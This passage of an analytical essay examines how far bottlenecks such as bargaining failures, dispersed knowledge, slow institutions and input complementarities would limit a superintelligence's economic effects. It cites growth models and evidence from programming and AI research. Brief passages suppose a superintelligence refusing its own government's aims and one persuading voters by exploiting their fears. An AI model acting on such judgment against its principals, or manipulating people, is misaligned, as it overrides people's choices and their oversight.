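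Disagreement about who would win can eliminate this range. If both states are certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war and will not accept less. Better reasoning would resolve some of these disagreements. When two general staffs have the same facts but reach different forecasts because war is complicated, Fearon attributes the difference to the limits of their reasoning, since fully rational agents with the same information should agree.

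But states also hide facts from each other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan could not correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder for Japan. AI may make such secrets more common. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence, points out that satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs.

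Even states that know everything about each other can go to war if they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. This can happen when whoever strikes first has a large advantage. Suppose that in the $100 example the attacker wins three times out of four. A surprise attack is then worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either side, so each needs at least $55 to stay peaceful, but there is only $100 to share. Both would be better off with $50 each than if both attacked, but neither can trust the other not to attack.

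A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose the two states have $100 to divide every year for five years, and the winner of a war takes all of it. Their chances are even this year, but from next year one of them will be certain to win:

1. If the declining state keeps the peace, the most it can get is this year's $100. After that, its rival can demand everything.
2. If it attacks now, it has an even chance of $500, less the cost of $20, which is worth $230.
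3. An equal split every year would give each state $250. Both would prefer this to war, but the rising state can't guarantee that it will still be sharing next year.

This is a simplified version of Fearon's model. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion.

A race to build superintelligence could produce a very large shift of this kind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates that a country which developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain an advantage that no other country could resist. Whether it kept its earlier treaties would then depend on its goodwill. Its rivals might be happy to share in the wealth that superintelligence could create, but still attack beforehand because nobody could guarantee them a share. The estimate is only a judgement, but the argument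 requires only a substantial chance that the country would gain such an advantage.

Fearon also discusses prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, as a possible cause of war. He finds this explanation less convincing, because states can usually add money to the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to share out building contracts.

### What machines could verify and promise

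Theorems about bargaining set necessary limits, but only where agents can hide facts and break promises. Machines might change both conditions.

If a machine could check what the object was worth to the buyer and the seller, no private information would be left and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result would not apply. AI systems might let each other inspect their records, which people can't do with their minds. Between rival states, however, facts that would prove a state's strength may also help its enemy, a problem Japan faced in 1904. Openness also doesn't remove the fear of a shift in power, and a government that learned exactly how close its rival was to superintelligence might attack sooner.

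Software allows commitments that people can't make unaided. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose two states let such programs decide whether to attack, and each submits this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold fire. Otherwise attack." Both programs hold fire, with no need for a court or police force to intervene. Neither state can gain by submitting a more aggressive program, because its rival's program would detect the difference and attack too.

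Trusting such a program is harder than writing it. A test for identical code would fail over a single extra space, so practical versions have to judge how the other program behaves, and Rice's theorem rules out a method that does this correctly for every program. Programs written to be easy to check would avoid that difficulty, but today's AI models consist of billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand. Each state also has to know that the program it inspected is the one controlling the weapons, and that nobody will replace it later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that a superintelligence might refuse to help its own country dominate others. This raises the same problems, because the refusal would reassure foreign governments only if they could confirm it and be sure that nobody could train it away.

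An honest mediator who has to rely on what the parties say can't beat the 27/32 limit, and a mediator out for profit does worse. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's method, a broker who wanted to earn as much as possible in the standard example would arrange a sale only when the buyer valued the item at least $500 more than the seller did. Those sales would secure half of the possible gains, and the broker would keep half of that. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2024) finds that whether a self-interested broker preserves some fixed fraction of the gains depends on the circumstances.

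Binding promises would help with private information too. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already shown that parties can carry out every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, as long as they can't back out after learning they will probably lose. The two farmers could sign such a contract in winter, before either knows how dry the summer will be, and both could expect to gain from it, even though one of them would want to leave by July. If machines became much better than people at making binding commitments, they could recover gains that human bargainers lose.

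### Hayek and the single planner

A single owner of both farms would have nobody to bargain with. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century over whether a single planner could run a whole economy in this way, and Hayek (1945) made the best-known case against it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He granted that if one mind had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But he argued that nobody ever has it all, because it is scattered among many people whose pieces of knowledge often contradict each other. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat came free this morning. A planning office that turned such facts into statistics would lose the details that made them useful.

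Markets can use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else. Hardly any of them need to know whether the price rose because a mine closed or because someone found a new use for tin.

Hayek's main objection to central planning was that the planner lacks the numbers to put into the equations, and a faster computer doesn't supply them. Unlimited computation would remove a different objection, that nobody could solve so many equations in time. Planners have long hoped that machines would solve them. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* notes that Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and that the Polish economist Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

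Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could supply many of them. A shopkeeper's feel for what will sell used to be impossible to pass on, and now a retailer's head office can learn much of it from sales records. In their model, a head office can either run local businesses itself or leave them to their managers. Central control makes a manager's effort more valuable by coordinating it with the rest of the firm. Let λ be the factor by which it does so, and α the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could achieve alone. With N similar businesses, of which the head office has the capacity to deal with K, central control is certain to be better if

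λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafés where α is one half, if the head office can keep track of only ten cafés, coordination must make effort more than fifteen times as valuable to meet this condition. If it can keep track of all 100, a factor of a little over 1.5 is enough. Central control might be better even below these values. Firms have already moved in this direction. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

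Some of Hayek's argument would still hold even if AI became far better at gathering and processing facts, because certain facts don't exist until someone makes a choice. Daron Acemoglu notes in Project Syndicate that Hayek thought markets produce new information as well as process what already exists. A shopper, for example, may not know whether she would pay $6 for a new kind of bread until she sees it on the shelf. A planner could find out by offering the bread at several prices, but it would then be running something much like a market and would have to wait for the results.

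Other information is out of date by the time it arrives. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a vehicle there has to avoid rocks by itself, however intelligent its controllers on Earth are. People also conceal facts when they benefit from doing so. Soviet factory managers understated what their plants could produce because honest reports would have led to higher targets. Sensors in every workshop would have caught some of them, but would also have meant much closer surveillance.

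Other agents would also have better machines. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe that AI systems would themselves multiply the situations that a plan has to cover. A planner with future computers might manage today's economy very well, but the future economy will contain millions of other AI systems whose next moves are about as hard to predict as the planner's own.

The economist Heng-Fu Zou concludes in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that AI strengthens the case for certain kinds of planning but Hayek's argument survives. That seems right, though the surviving argument is narrower than the position Hayek defended. Hayek wrote that even a single all-knowing mind would have to attach a number to each scarce resource and adjust its plans by comparing those numbers. Such a mind would need something like prices, but it could calculate them itself without private owners or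 competition.

### The price of a single decision-maker

If one superintelligence controlled both sides of every deal, the two sides would not hide information from each other, break promises or go to war. The superintelligence would also be a dictator in the sense of Arrow's theorem, at least if it followed its own preferences. If it tried to follow everyone else's, it would have to choose how to weigh them, and the people it ruled could not make it reconsider.

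Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to produce larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power and give people less reason to invest in their own skills. Competition can waste effort, but it also limits the damage when one competitor is wrong. A single decision-maker that misjudged what people wanted could keep making that mistake for a very long time.

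People already make partial versions of this bargain. They give courts the power to settle disputes and governments the power to enforce contracts, and they try to keep both accountable through elections, appeals and divided powers. An AI system that enforced treaties but had no say over their terms would remove much of Fearon's problem while leaving others to choose the aims. But it would have to be strong enough to punish a state that broke a treaty, and it is hard to see who could restrain a system that strong.

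### Slow institutions

Sometimes a change takes years even when everyone who matters wants it. Factories that adopted electric power at first often replaced the central steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came decades later, when builders designed new factories around small motors on each machine. A superintelligence could have designed the better layout on the first day, but the owners would still have had to believe in it, pay for it and retrain the staff.

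Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this to be the general pattern. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They place themselves between a camp that assumes superintelligence will remove every bottleneck, a view they call technological determinism, and a camp that treats existing professions, rules and organisations as fixed and insists that technology adapt to them.

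Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Determinists say AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and their opponents answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck but complain that the discussion usually stops there. They want it to also cover how to speed up testing, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change.

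They are somewhat unfair to Amodei. They cite his forecast of a century's progress in a few years as determinism, but he counts constraints from humans among his five limiting factors. Their own forecast also rests mostly on technologies that people had to learn to use. A company run entirely by AI systems would have no staff to retrain and could copy a successful branch overnight. If such companies outcompeted older ones, organisational change might be much faster than it was with electricity. But they would still need permits, customers and legal protection, all of which would depend on people.

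### Defects and legitimate choices

Kapoor and colleagues think that slowing down can provide valuable time, but that defending the status quo for its own sake blocks progress. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. In other cases, it is often harder to tell whether a rule provides valuable time or just protects the status quo.

In November 2026, several US communities voted against data centres in local ballots. People who oppose data centres near their homes commonly object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. For anyone trying to build AI quickly, these votes are a bottleneck, just as a shortage of chips would be.

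The voters' decision differs from a two-year wait for a permit at an understaffed office, which is a defect that nobody chose and nobody would defend. The voters decided openly about burdens they would bear, so someone who wants AI to advance faster can regret the result without finding fault with how they reached it. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that people may still want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine would do it better. A society that accepts slower courts for this reason has not necessarily made a mistake.

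A popular local restriction can still be open to criticism, because people outside the town have no vote on it and may lose something if every town imposes one. For example, patients may wait longer for a medicine that more computing power would help to find. The same problem arises with housing and power lines. National governments sometimes overrule local ones in such cases, and they can compensate the residents.

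Voters may also be reacting to hidden information and weak promises rather than pursuing different aims. A town cannot easily check a company's forecast of its water use, and has little power to make the company keep its promises after the building is up. Public meters and automatic penalties would solve much of this problem, and AI could make them cheap to run. If the company then offered to lower everyone's electricity bills and residents still voted no, it would most likely be because they valued quiet more than the money, which a superintelligence would have no grounds to call an error.

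A superintelligence might still be able to persuade almost any town to accept a data centre. Correcting false beliefs about water or pollution would remove a defect in the town's decision, but exploiting each resident's fears and vanities would override the residents' choice. One rough test is whether they would still agree after finding out exactly how it had persuaded them.

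## How far one scarce input holds back the rest

How much a scarce input holds back the rest of an economy depends on how well other inputs can replace it. If a town votes against a data centre, for example, it slows AI down only to the extent that other sites, better chips or more efficient programs can't make up for the loss. Economists express how easily one input can replace another as a single number, the elasticity of substitution. Much of the disagreement about growth in an economy with superintelligence is about the size of that number and whether the scarce input would stay scarce.

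### Complements and substitutes

Gas ovens and electric ovens are substitutes, because a baker who is short of one can use more of the other. An oven and flour are complements, because extra flour is of little use without an oven to bake it in. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this difference. If the price of one input falls by 1 per cent relative to another, producers use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. For left and right shoes σ is 0, since nobody would buy extra left shoes because they got cheaper. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

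Suppose that output Y depends on intelligence I and on all other inputs R, such as machines, materials and experiments. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity (CES) production function. With equal weights it is

Y = [½ I^(−r) + ½ R^(−r)]^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ.

Start with one unit of each input, so that output is also 1. Then keep R fixed and let I grow without limit:

1. If σ is below 1, r is positive, so I^(−r) shrinks towards zero.
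2. Only the R term is left, and output approaches (½)^(−1/r), which equals 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). It never passes this maximum.
3. If σ is above 1, r is negative, so I^(−r) grows without limit and output does too.
4. At σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of I × R, which also has no maximum.

| σ | Output when I is 10 | I is 100 | I is a million | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
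| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

Output has a maximum in the first four rows, but that maximum ranges from about a third above the starting level to 512 times it. A forecaster therefore learns very little from knowing that a maximum exists without also knowing σ. At σ = 0.5, which gives the same formula as Amdahl's law, the marginal returns to intelligence fall quickly. One per cent more intelligence adds half a per cent to output at the start, but only a hundredth of a per cent once intelligence has risen a hundredfold.

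We may not be able to tell from past experience which row is right. After a tenfold rise in intelligence, output would be 2.9 times its starting level at σ = 0.9 and 3.2 times at σ = 1, a difference that ordinary errors in economic statistics could hide. The formula also assumes that σ is the same at every level of I, which nobody can check far outside the range of past data.

Equal weights only simplify the calculation. If intelligence accounts for a share s of initial costs, the maximum is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

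### Baumol's cost disease and Restrepo's bottlenecks

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why services such as teaching and live music keep getting more expensive while manufactured goods get cheaper. On an imaginary island with 100 workers, people always want one hour of nursing for every meal. At first each worker can produce either one meal or one hour of nursing in an hour, so 50 cook and 50 nurse. Machines then make the cooks ten times as productive. About 9 cooks are now enough and the other 91 workers can nurse, so the island gets about 91 of each instead of 50. Even if cooking took no labour, the island could not get more than 100 of each.

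The nurses are no better at their job than before, but they have to earn as much as cooks or they would leave to cook, so an hour of nursing now costs ten meals instead of one. This is called Baumol's cost disease. The islanders are still better off and get more nursing than they used to. But nearly everyone now works as a nurse, and nursing isn't becoming more productive, so further progress in cooking hardly raises total output.

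In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Other work is supplementary, meaning output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and the value of one more unit stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests that producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and perhaps the work of academic economists are supplementary.

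His definition covers more than hard caps on output. In the CES formula, R is a bottleneck by that definition at any finite σ. At σ = 2, for example, output has no maximum, but the value of an extra unit of R keeps rising if R stays fixed.

Restrepo proves that machines will eventually take part in all bottleneck work if AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation and the supply of computation keeps growing. If some bottleneck work were left to people alone, its value would rise with output until having a machine do it was worth the computation, however much it needed. Once machines take part in all bottleneck work, output grows in proportion to computing power. People can still earn wages, but no more than the cost of the computation that would replace them, so their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

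The model's only inputs are human labour and a bundle of computing power and energy. The proof doesn't cover a year's wait to see whether a drug works, because waiting isn't labour and computation can't replace it.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops the first premise. Moravec's paradox is that abilities people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often the hardest to automate. In Bara's version of the model, workers would keep a fixed share of income if even one essential physical task needed infinite computation. If the task needed only a very large amount, automation would come later. In his example, physical work takes ten million times as much computation as thinking. With computing power growing by 22 per cent a year, machines take over the thinking after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. It is hard to believe that any physical task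 needs infinite computation, since the human brain controls a body using the equivalent of perhaps 10^15 operations a second.

### What the main models assume and find

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The intelligence sector covers everything people could do remotely. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court take a great deal of thought but count as physical because someone has to be there. They treat the two sectors as complements and take σ to be between about 0.5 and 0.7, a range from research on workers and machines in manufacturing. With equal weights, maximum output would be between 2 and 5 times the starting level. They say intelligence "saturates" because it removes waste from the use of physical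 inputs until none is left.

In their main simulation, wages first rise and then fall as machines take over the intelligence sector, because workers crowd into physical jobs. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages instead rise throughout automation and level off later.

The saturation follows from assuming that the sectors are complements and that physical inputs barely grow compared with AI. Kording and Marinescu offer evidence for diminishing returns to intelligence. Among the top 3 per cent of earners, measured cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. A study that selected children with IQs above 140 turned away two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low. But people differ from each other far less than a person differs from a superintelligence, which could also make a million copies of itself. Kording and Marinescu also cite estimates that research productivity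 falls by 8 to 10 per cent a year. That may only mean that the remaining problems are harder, which is a separate matter from whether intelligence needs physical inputs.

Their figures on chatbots are more direct. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time. American users saved 5.4 per cent, or 1.4 per cent averaged over all workers, including non-users. But the American survey dates from late 2024, before programmers had agents that could carry out whole tasks alone.

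Benjamin Jones applies the same mathematics to research. He asks how much faster a field would advance on a fixed budget if AI improved without limit. About a third of research spending goes on things other than staff. He takes σ = 0.5 as his main example, which is roughly what he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had estimated for the typical scientific or technical field. (They had compared teams of people, so the figure may not carry over to machines.) If AI became infinitely good at the tasks it does, these would be the largest possible gains:

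| Tasks that AI does | Research goes faster by at most |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90 per cent of human tasks | 225 times |

The share of tasks AI can do matters far more than how well it does them. To make a field advance ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it was at them. If it did 80 per cent of them, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough. Jones expects the gains to be large in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest in drug development and particle physics.

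He adds that the economy would face a "double bottleneck". A field's slowest tasks largely determine how fast it advances, and living standards then depend largely on the fields that advance slowest.

The economist Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti developed the best-known model of the whole economy. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) calls scarce tasks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's example, the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 when a rubber seal failed.

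With σ set at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI became infinitely productive at everything the software industry does, about 2 per cent of the economy, total output would rise by less than 1 per cent. If AI became infinitely productive at all the thinking people could do from a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth.

These results are very sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 for the elasticity between workers and machines, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review with a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. If σ were 0.87, the calculation for thinking would give a fifteenfold rise instead of a rise of less than a fifth.

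Computers provide some evidence that σ is below 1. If it is, total spending on an input falls as the input gets cheaper, because producers don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of business income going to computers has dropped from about 4.3 per cent in 2000 to 3.0 per cent, while computing power has grown enormously. The share rose during the 1990s, though, so the pattern has not always held.

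Charles Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, also points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. This is weaker evidence of a limit than it sounds, because if computers earn 4 per cent of income, a hundred-million-fold increase would only about double output even at σ = 1, where output has no maximum.

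In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. In one simulation, machines improve at the pace of American business since 1950. Growth reaches 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above the old trend. In another, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did. Growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so in practice growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. If some tasks do always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year.

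Under the slower assumptions, nobody could tell for 75 years whether all tasks would eventually be automated or a few never would, because the two paths hardly differ until then.

Jones and Tonetti base their historical estimates partly on ChatGPT's judgments of how far 150 tasks in each industry had been automated over the past century. They call this measurement heroic. By their main estimate, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1. Their forecasts have also changed between drafts. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes a version in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes one whose fastest scenario has growth of 13 per cent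 by then. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. Raising output takes progress on nearly every link, whereas an attacker only has to break one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

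### Moving and making the scarce input

Part of the gap between these results has nothing to do with σ. When Jones and Tonetti calculate the effect of automating a third of the economy, the people whose work machines take over do nothing afterwards. Benjamin Jones lets a laboratory spend the money it saves on the tasks that are still scarce. If everything that automation frees is equally useful in the remaining tasks, the exponent in the formula for the maximum rises from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ):

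| Share automated | σ | Freed inputs stay idle | Freed inputs move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 90 per cent | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 90 per cent | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

A programmer needs years to become a surgeon, so the right-hand column is too high for the first few years, and the left-hand column is too low for the long run.

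Erdil and Besiroglu use the bottom right figure, a hundredfold rise in output, as one of their arguments for explosive growth. The rise would meet their standard of 30 per cent a year if it took less than about 17 years. They consider this their weakest argument, because nobody knows what share of tasks would resist automation, and because it assumes practically unlimited machine labour. If AI supplied only ten times as much labour as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold.

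In their stronger arguments, the scarce input isn't fixed. In the CES formula, doubling both I and R doubles output whatever σ is. Output has a maximum only because R stays the same while I grows. If AI systems can build robots, power stations and laboratories, R grows too. People have always been the hardest input to increase, because an economy can't use its profits to produce more adults within a few years, but it could use them to build more machines that do an adult's work.

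New ideas would then make growth accelerate. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have estimated how quickly ideas get harder to find, and their figures imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent. If twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much, the extra ideas raise output to two and a half times its original level. The economy can reinvest the extra output, so each doubling of inputs comes sooner than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates as long as doubling the inputs would raise output by at least 60 per cent before counting the new ideas. That threshold could be met even if some inputs, such as land, can't be multiplied.

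They also show that growth could be explosive without new ideas. At the hardware prices they used, the computing power to match one human brain cost about $15,000. An economy that saved a fifth of its income could then add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, the argument fails at those prices. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

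Kording and Marinescu doubt that physical inputs can keep up. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, and the decline is slowing, whereas the price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. These trends show that robots will be scarcer than intelligence, which few people dispute, but not that robots will be scarcer than they are today. By Binder's figures, even a $30,000 robot that can do a person's job pays for itself in weeks.

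Erdil and Besiroglu take limits on the speed of building more seriously. China's economy has grown by about 10 per cent a year for long periods and by 15 per cent at its fastest, so explosive growth would require twice the best rate on record. They think this could be possible if AI helped to build, but they are not sure.

Laws can create weak links too. If the law requires judges and doctors to supervise every AI decision, people will keep doing those tasks however capable the machines are. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that growth might never become explosive if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks and σ were about a third. Output would then rise eightfold in total, by the formula for freed inputs, and the rise could be slow. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

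In their model, the first years of automation are also a poor guide to the later ones. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1 per cent of all tasks each year, doing them in unlimited quantity. Output rises by 23 per cent in the first ten years, as the human share of tasks falls from 100 to 90 per cent, but quadruples in the ten years when that share falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

None of this helps with an input that can't be made, such as the time a drug trial needs to follow its patients.

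### Evidence from programming and AI research

Programmers adopted AI early, and outsiders can count what they produce at each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers save changes in bundles called commits, then submit pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes join the main program. The last stage is a release, a version for users.

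The first tools, which suggested code as people typed, raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work under a developer's eye brought the increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. Much less of the gain reached users:

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
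| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues find that this pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. They also found that the number of new apps rose across four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users need time to find the good ones.

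This is some of the best direct evidence for weak links, but the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use and can't measure quality well. Part of the drop at the first stage may reflect only that AI writes longer code than people do.

This σ gives little guidance about far stronger systems, because it describes how the stages fit together while people do the later ones. None of the tools chose which projects to start or when to release a program. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a tool that enters at a later stage has a larger effect on the final product, and a system that needs no human review removes the limit at that stage. The figures therefore predict what happens if AI gets much better only at writing code. The limited use of new apps might last longer, since better programming doesn't give people more hours to use software.

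*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled, and the company did not have to undo a larger share of them. Reviews took about 10% longer after developers adopted AI. Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Human review was evidently not a hard limit at this level, since the same people handled about twice as much. But the company judged its staff by the number of pull requests, which gave them a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, and that number doesn't measure how much the products improved. The result also doesn't extend to a hundredfold increase, because the same reviewers couldn't read that much. They would have to trust AI to check most of it or leave most of it unused.

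AI research is the case that matters most for how soon stronger systems arrive. Benjamin Jones cites PaperBench, a 2025 test by Starace and colleagues in which AI agents tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The test splits the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best agent completed 21 per cent of them.

If that were the share of all human research tasks that AI could take over, Benjamin Jones's formula would put the largest possible speed-up at 3.6 times. But a result from 2025 is a poor guide to today's agents, and replicating a finished paper doesn't involve choosing what to study. When an agent succeeds at some tasks and fails at others, a person also has to check which ones succeeded.

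The tasks that agents fail at today may not remain bottlenecks. If an AI company can check whether a new agent does better at a task by running the code, it can train agents for that task. It can't shorten a months-long training run that way, so as agents improve, more of the waiting may be for computers rather than people.

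## How to tell which bottlenecks would last

A task that AI agents fail at this year may stop being a bottleneck within months, whereas no agent will ever send a signal faster than light. Most proposed bottlenecks fall somewhere between these extremes. Five questions help to place them:

1. Is it a theorem or law, a conjecture, an observed regularity or a choice? A trusted conjecture can fall, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations with versions for the proof-checking language Lean. Regularities are less reliable still. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a model from 1960 in which the world's population, if it kept to its past pattern of growth, would become infinite by 2026. A choice lasts as long as people keep making it.
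2. Does it block the aim itself or only one route to it? In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never know the chemical composition of the stars, which nobody could visit. Within 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff had identified sodium in the Sun from dark lines in its light.
3. How many orders of magnitude away is it? The answer means little without a growth rate. Something that grows tenfold a year reaches a limit a million times away in six years, while something that grows by 3 per cent a year takes 467.
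4. Can more thinking enlarge the scarce input? By a figure that Thorstad cites, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the old pace because companies put far more people and money into the research. AI could supply more researchers, but it can't supply patients who have already taken a new drug for ten years.
5. If it binds, how much is lost? This depends partly on how easily other inputs can stand in for the scarce one, which economists measure by σ. Airliners have hardly become faster since the 1960s, yet they carry more than thirty times as many passengers.

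Genewein and colleagues give three examples of aims that their table of limits isn't enough to assess: curing ageing, simulating full human brains, and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. The five questions can help assess them further, but only once each aim is defined more precisely.

### Curing ageing

An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. A cure for aging, strictly defined, would stop that risk from rising. People would still die of accidents and infections. If everyone kept the death rate of a thirty-year-old in a rich country, about one in a thousand a year, they would live another 1,000 years on average.

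No known law forbids a much longer human lifespan. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't rule out repair, because a body takes in energy and gives off heat. Human ageing is therefore an observed regularity. Amodei points out that some turtles live for 200 years and that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. Neither fact shows that a human body could last for centuries, and he accepts that there is no guarantee. Doubling the lifespan, or even multiplying it by about twelve as the strict cure would, is also a modest change by the standards of physics.

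Doctors might slow the damage, repair it or replace worn-out organs, but they couldn't replace the brain without replacing the person.

More thinking could produce more candidate treatments and better laboratories, but researchers would still have to wait for people to age. Amodei notes that they might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without yet knowing it. They could get a strong hint sooner by studying older volunteers. Suppose that 10,000 people aged 70 take a treatment that freezes their risk of dying at 2 per cent a year, and 10,000 others don't. After five years, about 950 of the treated people and 1,180 of the others would have died, a difference far too large to be chance. In the same trial with thirty-year-olds, about 50 of the treated people and 62 of the others would die, which could easily be chance. Even the trial in 70-year-olds would show only that the treatment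 had paused ageing for five years.

The longest-lasting bottleneck, then, would probably be the wait to learn whether a treatment keeps working. People could start taking it before anyone knew, at some risk. Amodei suggests that those who reached 150 might live to see the next improvement, and so on. But about 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases of old age, so even a short delay would lead to a great many deaths.

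### Simulating a whole human brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match what a brain does, from an emulation, which has to do it through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

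If any network of the right size counts, researchers have already succeeded. One group ran 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, at between a sixty-fifth and a hundred-and-nineteenth of real speed. But they had to estimate the connections from scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each containing a huge number of neurons. For an emulation, the distances are much larger:

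| Input | Largest so far in humans | Whole brain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue imaged finely enough to show synapses | 1 cubic millimetre | 1.2 million cubic millimetres | about 10^6 |
| Image data | 1.4 petabytes | 2 to 2.8 million petabytes | about 10^6 |
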